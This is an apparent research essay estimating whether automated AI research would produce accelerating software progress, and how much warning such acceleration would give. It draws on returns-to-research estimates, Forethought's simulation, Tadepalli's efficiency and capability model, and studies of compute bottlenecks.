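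The choice of benchmark can also hide how limited an acceleration is. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate alone. Tests of coding or optimisation would then show a real feedback loop while tests of other abilities showed steady progress, and people could reasonably disagree about which to believe.

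Companies can track most of this better than outsiders can, because they know their own headcount, how they divide their compute and when they changed their tests. They may therefore have records of drift that a regulator cannot see. Those records would remove much of the problem with inputs, but not the problems with benchmarks or with gains that pass between companies.

### What longer records have settled

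Economists have a much longer series and still disagree about its shape. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted world output since 10,000 BCE to the software equation with random shocks added and an exponent B in place of ε. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive, meaning that it accelerates toward infinity in finite time.

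Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is more than twenty times the exponent of a loop at r = 1.05, so the curvature should be far easier to see, and it is visible over twelve thousand years of data. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted equation's predictions. Under that equation, the median date of infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about one in 10^69. A statistical test also rejects exponential growth for a version of the series going back a million years.

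*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes refitting the equation to the data before each date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th, even though the fits already included the early Industrial Revolution. All four data points since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. The earlier curve gave little reason to expect the burst of acceleration, and growth afterwards was slower and steadier than the curve implied. Output per person in the United States appears to have grown exponentially since 1820, at about 1.7 per cent a year. Roodman thinks it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause".

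More data does not always help. When Roodman used annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, the estimate of B fell from 0.55 to 0.43, probably because the economy's short-run swings tend to reverse themselves. The treatment of quarterly readings did not account for this problem of related errors.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population figures and predicted, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968, eight years after they published, and has since fallen by half. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Roodman reviews, instead fitted the history of world output with a sum of exponentials. Each exponential has a constant growth rate, and the faster ones start so small that they are undetectable for a long time before they dominate.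 Hanson's next phase would have a doubling time of days. If growth works like that, a steady curve is no reassurance, because the next phase may already be under way at a size too small to measure.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear earlier than growth itself. He set out six tests of whether information technology was about to push economic growth above 20 per cent a year. Rising productivity growth is the most obvious, but Nordhaus says it does not provide "a strong differential diagnosis", since it could have other causes. For the United States, four of the six tests came out negative or ambiguous. The other two, rises in capital's share of income and in the share of computers, software and similar assets in total capital, were weakly positive, and extending those trends put the singularity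 about a century away or more. But the extrapolation rather assumes its answer, because it carries slow past trends forward, while capital would build up faster and faster in an economy heading for a singularity.

The updated version, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), keeps three of the six tests. It drops two because they are hard to measure. It drops another, a rising ratio of capital to output, because its authors expect the ratio eventually to fall if growth explodes. Economists who share a theory of the singularity thus disagree about whether this ratio, one of its main signs, should rise or fall.

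In July 2026, two of the tracker's twelve indicators showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Both strong readings come from old upward trends that have continued. They count as strong because the method compares recent values with a level held flat from 2010, which its designers chose deliberately so that the persistence of a trend would count as evidence. The same figures might well look ordinary if they were compared with the trend itself.

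Estimates of even a single year's productivity growth can differ by as much as the effect that people are looking for. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, the director of the Stanford lab, that American productivity grew about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. He read this as the start of a "harvest phase" for AI, but said that several more periods of growth were needed to confirm it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put growth in the same year at about 1.9 per cent, just below the long-run average.

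### Whether the threshold has to be read

Defenders of the long warning can reply that loops just above and just below the threshold still differ little after five years. By then, a loop with r = 0.95 is only 13 per cent slower than at the start, and one with r = 1.05 is only 15 per cent faster. A government that responds to the pace of progress, whatever its cause, can manage without knowing r.

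The reply is weaker if r changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues think research is probably becoming more responsive to better AI, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Eight years of readings would then give an average of past returns, and current returns might be well above that average by the time anyone trusted the result.

Governments can justify cheap precautions by the pace of progress alone, but halting a profitable project is harder to justify unless people believe that the acceleration will continue. Those who would lose by the halt could attribute the acceleration to new chips, easy tasks or a changed benchmark. Near the threshold they might be right, and for years the data would not rule out their explanations.

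## The case that there would be little time even near the threshold

The warning times in the last two sections are based on roughly today's pace, with software tripling each year, and a faster starting pace would shorten them all proportionally. On the third view, software might improve several times faster from the day AI systems took over all the research, and a value of r near one would mean only that this new pace held steady.

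In the long-warning case, warning time is the interval between a 25% rise in the pace and a fourfold rise. If the same loops start eight times faster, as in Forethought's median estimate, that interval falls from 21 years to about two and a half at r = 1.05, from six years to nine months at r = 1.2, and from two years to three months at r = 2. If both rises are measured from today's pace, a sudden eightfold jump passes them at the same time, leaving no warning.

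### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's 2025 simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can fully automate its research. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. The company's compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. The first doubling takes three months (Forethought's estimate of the recent doubling time) divided by the initial speed-up. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is λ adjusted for the compute that experiments need. After each doubling, the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its effective limits.

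Forethought ran this model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). Of the three main inputs, the initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, the returns parameter from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and the distance to the limits from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The less important p ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. Forethought spreads the speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

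In a run with every input at its median, the feedback adds little to the initial speed-up, which multiplies the pace by eight. The first doubling takes 11 days. The pace then rises for a little under five months, until r drops below one, and peaks about a third above its level just after the initial speed-up.

### Where the eightfold estimate comes from

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) combines several rough estimates, some of them from interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about the 900-fold scenario. Asked directly, the researchers expected AI progress as a whole to become between 2 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress and compute the other half, so it converts this to a tenfold speed-up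 in software. When the researchers instead estimated the separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up, almost three times the first figure.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew on interviews about the reverse case, in which each researcher has a tenth of the compute. Researchers thought they would make progress 40 per cent more slowly, which, with some further assumptions, implies a 21-fold speed-up from full automation. The scenario also added up specific gains, which gave a fivefold speed-up for AI that is probably somewhat less capable than Forethought's and a 417-fold speed-up for AI that is more capable.

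Forethought's own equation gives a 15-fold increase in pace, the product of two effects. With λ at 0.6 and labour supplying half the research input, 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. If each of them also thinks 30 times faster, the pace is multiplied by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone else's work. Forethought then chose a median of 8, below most of these figures, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

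A shortage of AI systems to do research is unlikely to limit the speed-up. Chan and colleagues divide the amount of text that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI system generates to do a day of human research. They estimate that the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people that leading companies employ.

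A company might not be able to use so much extra labour. The five interviewees expected experiments to be the bottleneck, since even a very large number of researchers would need compute to test their ideas. Forethought's equation assumes that extra labour can always make up for at least part of a shortage of compute. If experiments were strictly necessary, the speed-up could be far smaller.

Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. The tools available for dividing and recombining research therefore limit how much labour is useful at any moment. If those tools improve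 only fast enough to keep progress exponential, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

The third view depends on this kind of rise to a higher pace that then stays level. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase, once, the number who can work together, because AI systems can start with identical knowledge and share code and records directly. But the ceiling might also keep the initial speed-up well below a factor of eight, and hardly anyone has tried to measure that ceiling. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when extra agents stop helping.

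### What the simulation finds

Forethought's simulation starts with AI that already matches top human experts at AI research. In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happen within one year, and in 41 per cent they happen within four months. Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in 18 per cent of runs, and within four months in 12 per cent.

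These are years of overall progress. Software supplied half of that progress and compute is now fixed, so three years of progress in one year requires six years of software progress. If r stays at exactly one, this happens whenever the initial speed-up is at least six. Since 60 per cent of Forethought's range for the speed-up lies above six, the chance of three years of progress in one is then about the same as in the full simulation.

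Ten years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 20 and software limits at least ten orders of magnitude away. Speed-ups that large make up 17 per cent of the range. The chance of meeting both conditions is about 10 per cent, a little over half the figure from the full simulation. An r near one therefore makes the most extreme outcomes much less likely, while more moderate ones remain almost as likely.

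That comparison slightly favours the third view, because it ignores the slowdown as software approaches its limits. If r starts at one and falls as in the simulation, with the other inputs at their medians, the speed-up has to be nearly eight for three years of progress to fit into one. The chance of that is then about one half.

Over Forethought's full ranges, r matters more than the initial speed-up, especially for the chance of ten years of progress in one year, but small differences in r near the threshold matter much less. With all inputs at their medians, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress, and starting r at 1 instead of 1.2 reduces this to about 3.1 years. Lowering either r to 0.4 or the speed-up to two, the bottom of each range, reduces it to about one year.

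### How long the room for improvement would last

A tripling of software each year is a gain of 0.48 orders of magnitude. At eight times that pace, software gains 3.8 orders of magnitude a year. If Forethought is right that between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude remain, a loop running at that pace with r fixed at one would use them up in 1.6 to 4.2 years without accelerating.

| Initial speed-up | Orders of magnitude gained per year | Years to gain 6 orders | Years to gain 16 orders |
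|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The case for little time is strong in the last two rows and weak in the second. With a speed-up of only two, software has between 6 and 17 years of progress left, and much of the case for a long warning still holds. People who agree that r is close to one can therefore disagree by a factor of 16 about how long the remaining progress would take, purely because they assume different initial speed-ups.

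If AI becomes dangerous well before software reaches its limits, the time available is shorter than the table gives. Ord adds a reason to think that such models understate the change. They count software gains as extra AI labour, although developers could also use research to make each system more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. (Forethought makes a rough allowance for this by converting gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies.)

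A faster pace also makes a short lead matter more. A company six months behind the leader at eight times today's pace is as far behind in software as a company four years behind today. Ord argues that such gaps make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also expects larger jumps in ability from one model to the next, which would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. These effects don't depend on progress continuing to accelerate.

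### Chips, revenue and investment

Forethought's simulation holds compute fixed, but revenue from better AI also pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues combine this economic feedback with gains that pass between research fields in US National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155.

A simplified version of their argument shows why this matters most near the threshold. Suppose that each one per cent gain in software eventually leads companies to buy η per cent more chips. The extra chips run extra AI researchers, so research labour grows by 1 + η per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the condition for acceleration becomes:

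r(1 + η) > 1

η has to exceed only about 0.05 if r is 0.95, but 0.43 if r is 0.7. A small response from investors would therefore push a software loop that is just below the threshold over it, while a loop well below the threshold would need a large response.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere, output reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Six years is longer than software would take to reach its limits if it improved at eight times today's pace, partly because companies need years to build chip factories and data centres. The slower loops therefore shorten the warning most when the initial speed-up is small, which is where the long-warning view is otherwise strongest.

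A growing supply of chips would speed up progress even if better software did not lead to more chips. At present, growth in compute and staff mostly offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If AI did all the research and r were one, the growing efficiency of AI labour would offset that difficulty by itself, so any extra chips would speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of the world's stock of AI chips at 3.3-fold a year. If one company's compute grew at that rate and λ were 0.6, its pace of progress would roughly double each year. The 1.6 to 4.2 years in the table would shrink to between one and two years.

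### How far to trust the inputs

Critics object that Forethought's model is far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. For example, Forethought guesses that better training data could make learning between 3 and 300 times more efficient, and the critics see nothing in the argument that rules out 3,000 or 3 million. They also point out that much of the evidence for the initial speed-up comes from asking five employees to guess. They worry that readers will mistake a formal presentation for evidence.

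The defence of the model is that it is only four lines long, and that writing the guesses down lets others change them and see how the results change. Forethought also warns that it doesn't "put much faith in the specific numbers".

The objection most weakens the estimate of the limits, which matters a good deal for the chance of ten years of progress in one year but little for the chance of three. For the speed-up, the centre of the range matters much more than its width. With r fixed at one, widening the range to between 1 and 64, still centred on 8, lowers the chance of three years of progress in one only from 60 to 57 per cent, while a range from 1 to 16, centred on 4, gives 35 per cent. The interviews and the economic formula both depend on how far labour can replace experiments, so they cannot really settle whether 4 or 8 is the better centre.

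### Whether the speed-up would arrive all at once

The most important reply to the third view is that companies automate research gradually, so the initial speed-up would build up over months or years and might itself serve as the warning. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures consistent with this. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

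Forethought tested a gradual version of its simulation, in which AI at first adds 10 per cent to the pace of software progress and this boost grows steadily to its maximum over five years. Three years of progress fit into one in 59 per cent of runs, almost the same as before, and the share of runs with ten years of progress in one rose to 32 per cent. Forethought thinks this is because the gradual version uses more optimistic values for r and for the room left for improvement, since it starts earlier, before AI has used up the easier gains. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a gradual start would slow things down.

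The ramp affects warning time more than those probabilities do. Suppose the pace rises linearly from 1.1 to 8 times today's over five years, while r stays at one. The pace reaches the first mark (1.25 times today's) after about six weeks and the second (4 times today's) after about two years and one month. The warning is therefore about two years, the same as in the long-warning case at r = 2. Software improves a millionfold in three and a half years, compared with 1.6 years after a sudden jump.

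Two years is a real gain, but people would have to notice the change early to use it. The analyst in the last section, who fits a curve to quarterly measurements of software efficiency, would need nearly two years to become confident that progress was accelerating. By then the pace would be almost four times today's, and little warning time would be left.

The change could be visible sooner in records of how much work AI does. In the simple case where tasks are done one after another and automated tasks take no time, research runs 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20 per cent of the work and 4 times as fast when it does 75 per cent. If AI's share rose by five percentage points a month, as in the Anthropic figures, going from 20 to 75 per cent would take 11 months. This is only a rough guide, because a share of completed work is not the same as a share of research time, and the figures come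 from one company over five months.

By the same arithmetic, a steady rise in AI's share makes the pace of research double in less and less time. Going from no automation to half doubles the pace, and so does going from 75 to 87.5 per cent. If AI's share rises five points a month, the first doubling takes ten months, and the doubling from four times the original pace to eight takes two and a half.

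## Are returns to AI research close to one?

All three views are about a loop with r close to one, and the real loop may not be like that. Most published estimates of r have central values between 0.8 and 2, but their ranges run from about 0.4 to 3.6, and a loop at either end would behave very differently from one with r close to one.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The data are too thin to pin down λ and β separately, so analysts estimate their ratio. Jones's equation implies that the pace changes over time as follows:

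d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

Here g_A is the pace and g_R is the growth rate of research input, both on a natural-log scale, where tripling every year is 1.10. If the pace is steady, the left side is zero and the two terms on the right cancel, which gives:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

If software and research input both triple each year, r is one. If software triples while research input only doubles, r is about 1.6.

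When the pace is rising, the ratio underestimates r by the yearly change in ln g_A divided by βg_R, which is why a true r of one came out as 0.82 in the earlier example. The pace may well not have been steady over the last few years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering).

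The ratio of software growth to research input growth understates r if input growth had sped up and software had not yet caught up. It overstates r if reasoning models were a lucky discovery that temporarily made research more productive, because software would then have grown faster than the returns alone would allow.

### The published estimates

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. It measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of one is a little more than one standard error away.

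For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem solver, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress over several years. It therefore started from a loose assumption about r in each field and updated it on a single data point. The median estimate of r was above one in all four, but Epoch AI puts more weight on chess.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) applied a similar method to language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. It estimated returns of 1.89, with a 90 per cent range of 1.07 to 3.21. This is the only range in the table below that lies entirely above one.

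A second approach measures research input by the staff and compute of a single company, OpenAI. Its compute spending was growing at 1.3 a year on the log scale and its staff at 0.85. With compute at about two thirds of research spending, total input grew at about 1.15 a year. Software grew at about 1.1 a year, so r is about 0.96. Both approaches cover the same kind of AI, but their estimates of r differ by a factor of two because they count different things as research.

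| Software | Source | Measure of research input | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models | calculated from Ho and Whitfill's figures | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none |
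| AI software, with hardware growing | Forethought | mainly numbers of researchers | none | 1 to 4 |
| AI software, with hardware fixed | Forethought | as above, with a judgemental cut | none | 0.5 to 2 |
| AI software, for the simulation | Forethought | based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Running AI on a fixed task | Tadepalli | staff at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The three Forethought rows involve the most judgement. Forethought started with Epoch AI's estimates, including 1.4 for computer vision, and raised them because they leave out two sources of progress. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which could raise the estimates by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures largely leave out, could raise them by up to another factor of two. This gave the range of 1 to 4, which Forethought then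 roughly halved because all the historical data come from a period when compute was growing rapidly.

These studies also don't all measure how efficiently AI runs, which is what drives the loop. The computer vision figures measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a system needs to learn. The chess figures do measure running efficiency, but chess engines are very different from language models.

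Estimates of r outside AI vary much more. Epoch AI cites a value of 0.32 for the whole American economy, and its own replication gave 0.25. Forethought cites about 7 for computer hardware. This spread gives no reason to think that r tends towards one.

### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that AI supplies per unit of compute on those tasks.

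Self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and extra progress on one cannot make up for too little on the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but people still have to do the rest, and their work limits the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow, and a fixed research workforce can't sustain the rate of progress as ideas get harder to find.

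Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own returns parameter. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Capability returns are:

k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R)

The term g_h is the growth rate of AI's time horizon, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. Better software accounts for a share s of the horizon's growth, and more training compute accounts for the rest. How much a longer horizon speeds up research depends on the index k, which describes how quickly long tasks become rare, and on σ, which describes how easily progress on some tasks makes up for a lack of progress on others. At the baseline k, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before.

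| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth (log scale, per year) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Research labour growth, g_R (log scale, per year) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h (log scale, per year) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

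With the inputs at their baseline values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. Tadepalli then made 200,000 random draws of all six inputs from their ranges. Efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95 per cent of draws, and capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. The median capability return was only 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ lie mostly below their baselines.

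The returns to capability and efficiency both exceeded one in 49 per cent of draws. Only the return to capability did so in 37 per cent, only the return to efficiency in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

The more robust result is that efficiency is the likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

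The model stops short of full automation, leaves out the compute that experiments use, and treats an AI system with better research judgement than any human as only a cheaper researcher. These limits matter for estimating warning time, as does a mismatch in the data periods. The staff growth figure starts in late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

### Which growth rates to divide

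Tadepalli's baseline for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four quite different figures. Half the weight goes to a figure of 1.17 a year, based on the fall in the price of running openly available models to a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three, each with a sixth of the weight, are 0.99 for training efficiency in language models, 0.92 for training efficiency in computer vision, and 0.09 for the part of training progress that would have helped at any scale.

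The growth rate of research input is just as uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's main complaint is that ideas cross from one field or organisation to another, so a count of papers on language, or of staff at OpenAI, leaves out relevant work. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research. Because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, including it would lower the growth rate of research input and raise r. But outside ideas may be much less useful to the leading companies, since nobody knows whether they will work at the companies' scale.

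Tadepalli's appendix has enough figures to show how much these choices matter. Staff at the leading companies grew at 0.86 a year, research input including experimental compute grew at 1.15, and research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23 per cent, or 0.21 on the log scale. The table divides each efficiency figure by each of these growth rates.

| Efficiency growth | Staff at leading companies | Staff and experimental compute | Staff across the sector |
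|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models (1.17) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Training, language models (0.99) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Training, computer vision (0.92) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Training, gains at any scale (0.09) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The extremes are implausible because neither the whole sector nor the leading companies alone produce the relevant ideas, but the values in the table range from 0.1 to 5.7 without using any invented numbers. An analyst who trusts the price figures and thinks outside research matters a good deal would conclude that r is well above one, while another could use the same appendix to conclude that r is far below one.

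### A central estimate near one

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is only weak evidence that the loop is almost exactly at the threshold, because the range around it is wide. Suppose efficiency returns follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a log scale) that matches Tadepalli's median and interval. With λ at 0.5, the near-critical band runs from 0.91 to 1.11 if software has 20 doublings left, and from 0.96 to 1.04 if it has 53. Returns would have about an 18 per cent chance of falling in the wider band and about a 7 per cent chance of falling in the narrower one.

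So even with the wider band, the chance that r is near-critical is less than one in five. About 47 per cent of the distribution lies above the band and 36 per cent below it. There is a 22 per cent chance that r exceeds 1.5, which would make the pace double after six or fewer doublings of software, and a 17 per cent chance that r is below 0.7, which would make it halve after about five. Either change would be far faster than in the near-critical cases, where identifying the trend from the curve takes most of a decade.

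Better data could in principle show that r is near one, but the estimates would have to be much more precise. For half of the distribution to lie in the wider band, the 95 per cent interval would have to narrow to about 0.75 to 1.34, even if it were centred exactly on one. The chess estimate is nearly that precise, but it is centred on 0.83, so it implies only about a 27 per cent chance that r is in the band.

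Tadepalli's interval is probably too narrow as well. The method averages the uncertainty that each of the four sources reports but ignores how far apart their estimates are. A distribution that allowed for the gap between 0.09 and 1.17 would be wider and put less weight near one.

For the same reason, the 49 per cent figure is not evidence that returns are close to one. Any distribution with its median at the threshold puts about half its weight on each side, however wide it is.

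There seem to be few theoretical arguments for expecting r to be near one. Forethought thinks it very unlikely that returns would be exactly one, but suggests that people might keep progress steady by slowing it when it felt too fast and removing barriers when it felt too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID pandemic. That would hold the pace steady whatever r was, but it would require someone to notice the acceleration early, and whether anyone would is in dispute.

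### How strong the loop is now

The estimates so far describe a loop that AI runs largely on its own. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point on the index is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

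Their condition for self-sustaining growth is that the product of three numbers exceeds one. The first is the return to research, which they set at one because software and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point of capability, which nobody has measured well. The third is the number of capability points gained when software improves by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on the natural-log scale), which they put at 6.5. With these values, the product exceeds one only if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

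For the observed figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. By the end, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and faster engineers speed up only part of research, so the true average is probably lower.

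The product of the three numbers is about 0.56 on these figures, well below one. It measures the strength of the loop while humans still do much of the work, so it doesn't contradict a returns parameter near one after full automation.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions: that the gain was spread evenly, and that the return to research is one. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the recent rate would have been at the threshold. The return of one relies on an estimate of software progress from 2024. The newer estimate of tenfold a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, would double the return and lower the required gain to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent observed. Faster growth in research input since 2024 would raise the required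 gain again.

### Compute that research cannot do without

The estimates so far mostly ignore experiments. If experimental compute is fixed, the returns parameter is λ/β times labour's share of research input, which Ho and Whitfill put at about a third. This cuts every estimate to about a third of its value, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 0.96 to 0.32 for the estimate based on OpenAI.

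That adjustment assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute experiments need, but researchers who can train a given model with half the compute can also run twice as many experiments on it. If software reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, both inputs would grow together and the factor of three would disappear. Forethought adds that a large AI workforce could design better experiments, catch bugs before they wasted compute, and predict the results of large training runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, if companies kept using all their compute on each new model, experiments at the scale of the largest training runs would not need less compute.

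If experiments and labour are both strictly necessary, research could grow no faster than experimental compute, and no value of λ/β would produce an explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity is above one if companies can readily replace compute with labour, and zero if they need the two in fixed proportions. When they counted all research compute, the estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When they measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero.

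So data from the same companies over the same decade lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to be large. Ho, Whitfill and others have proposed experiments to test whether they do.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through an intermediate case, in which labour and compute are mild complements (ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83). Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and compute start out equally important, the ceiling on the speed-up is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 4 at ρ = −0.5.

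Under this formula, extra labour matters less as labour becomes abundant. With ρ at −0.2, a further one per cent of labour raises research input by 0.5 per cent before a 900-fold increase in labour, as in Forethought's simulation, and by 0.2 per cent after it. A loop whose returns parameter r was 1.5 just before the increase would have an r of 0.6 just after it. A correct estimate of r from the period of human research could therefore be a poor guide to the loop after automation. This fall in r would also mean that the initial speed-up faded, with no period of slow acceleration to observe.

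### Algorithms that work only at scale

Some algorithms help only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and Tadepalli uses their results. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, and a factor of about 2.6, or a tenth of the progress on a log scale, did not depend on size. The 0.09 in the table comes from this smaller factor, and if it were the right measure, r would be about 0.1.

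As compute grew, researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale. With compute fixed, there would be no new scales to explore. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so once compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too.

They also offer a more optimistic reading. Companies that expect to have ten times as much compute next year have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that work at that scale, and little incentive to look for ones that make better use of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers would look for more efficient algorithms, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

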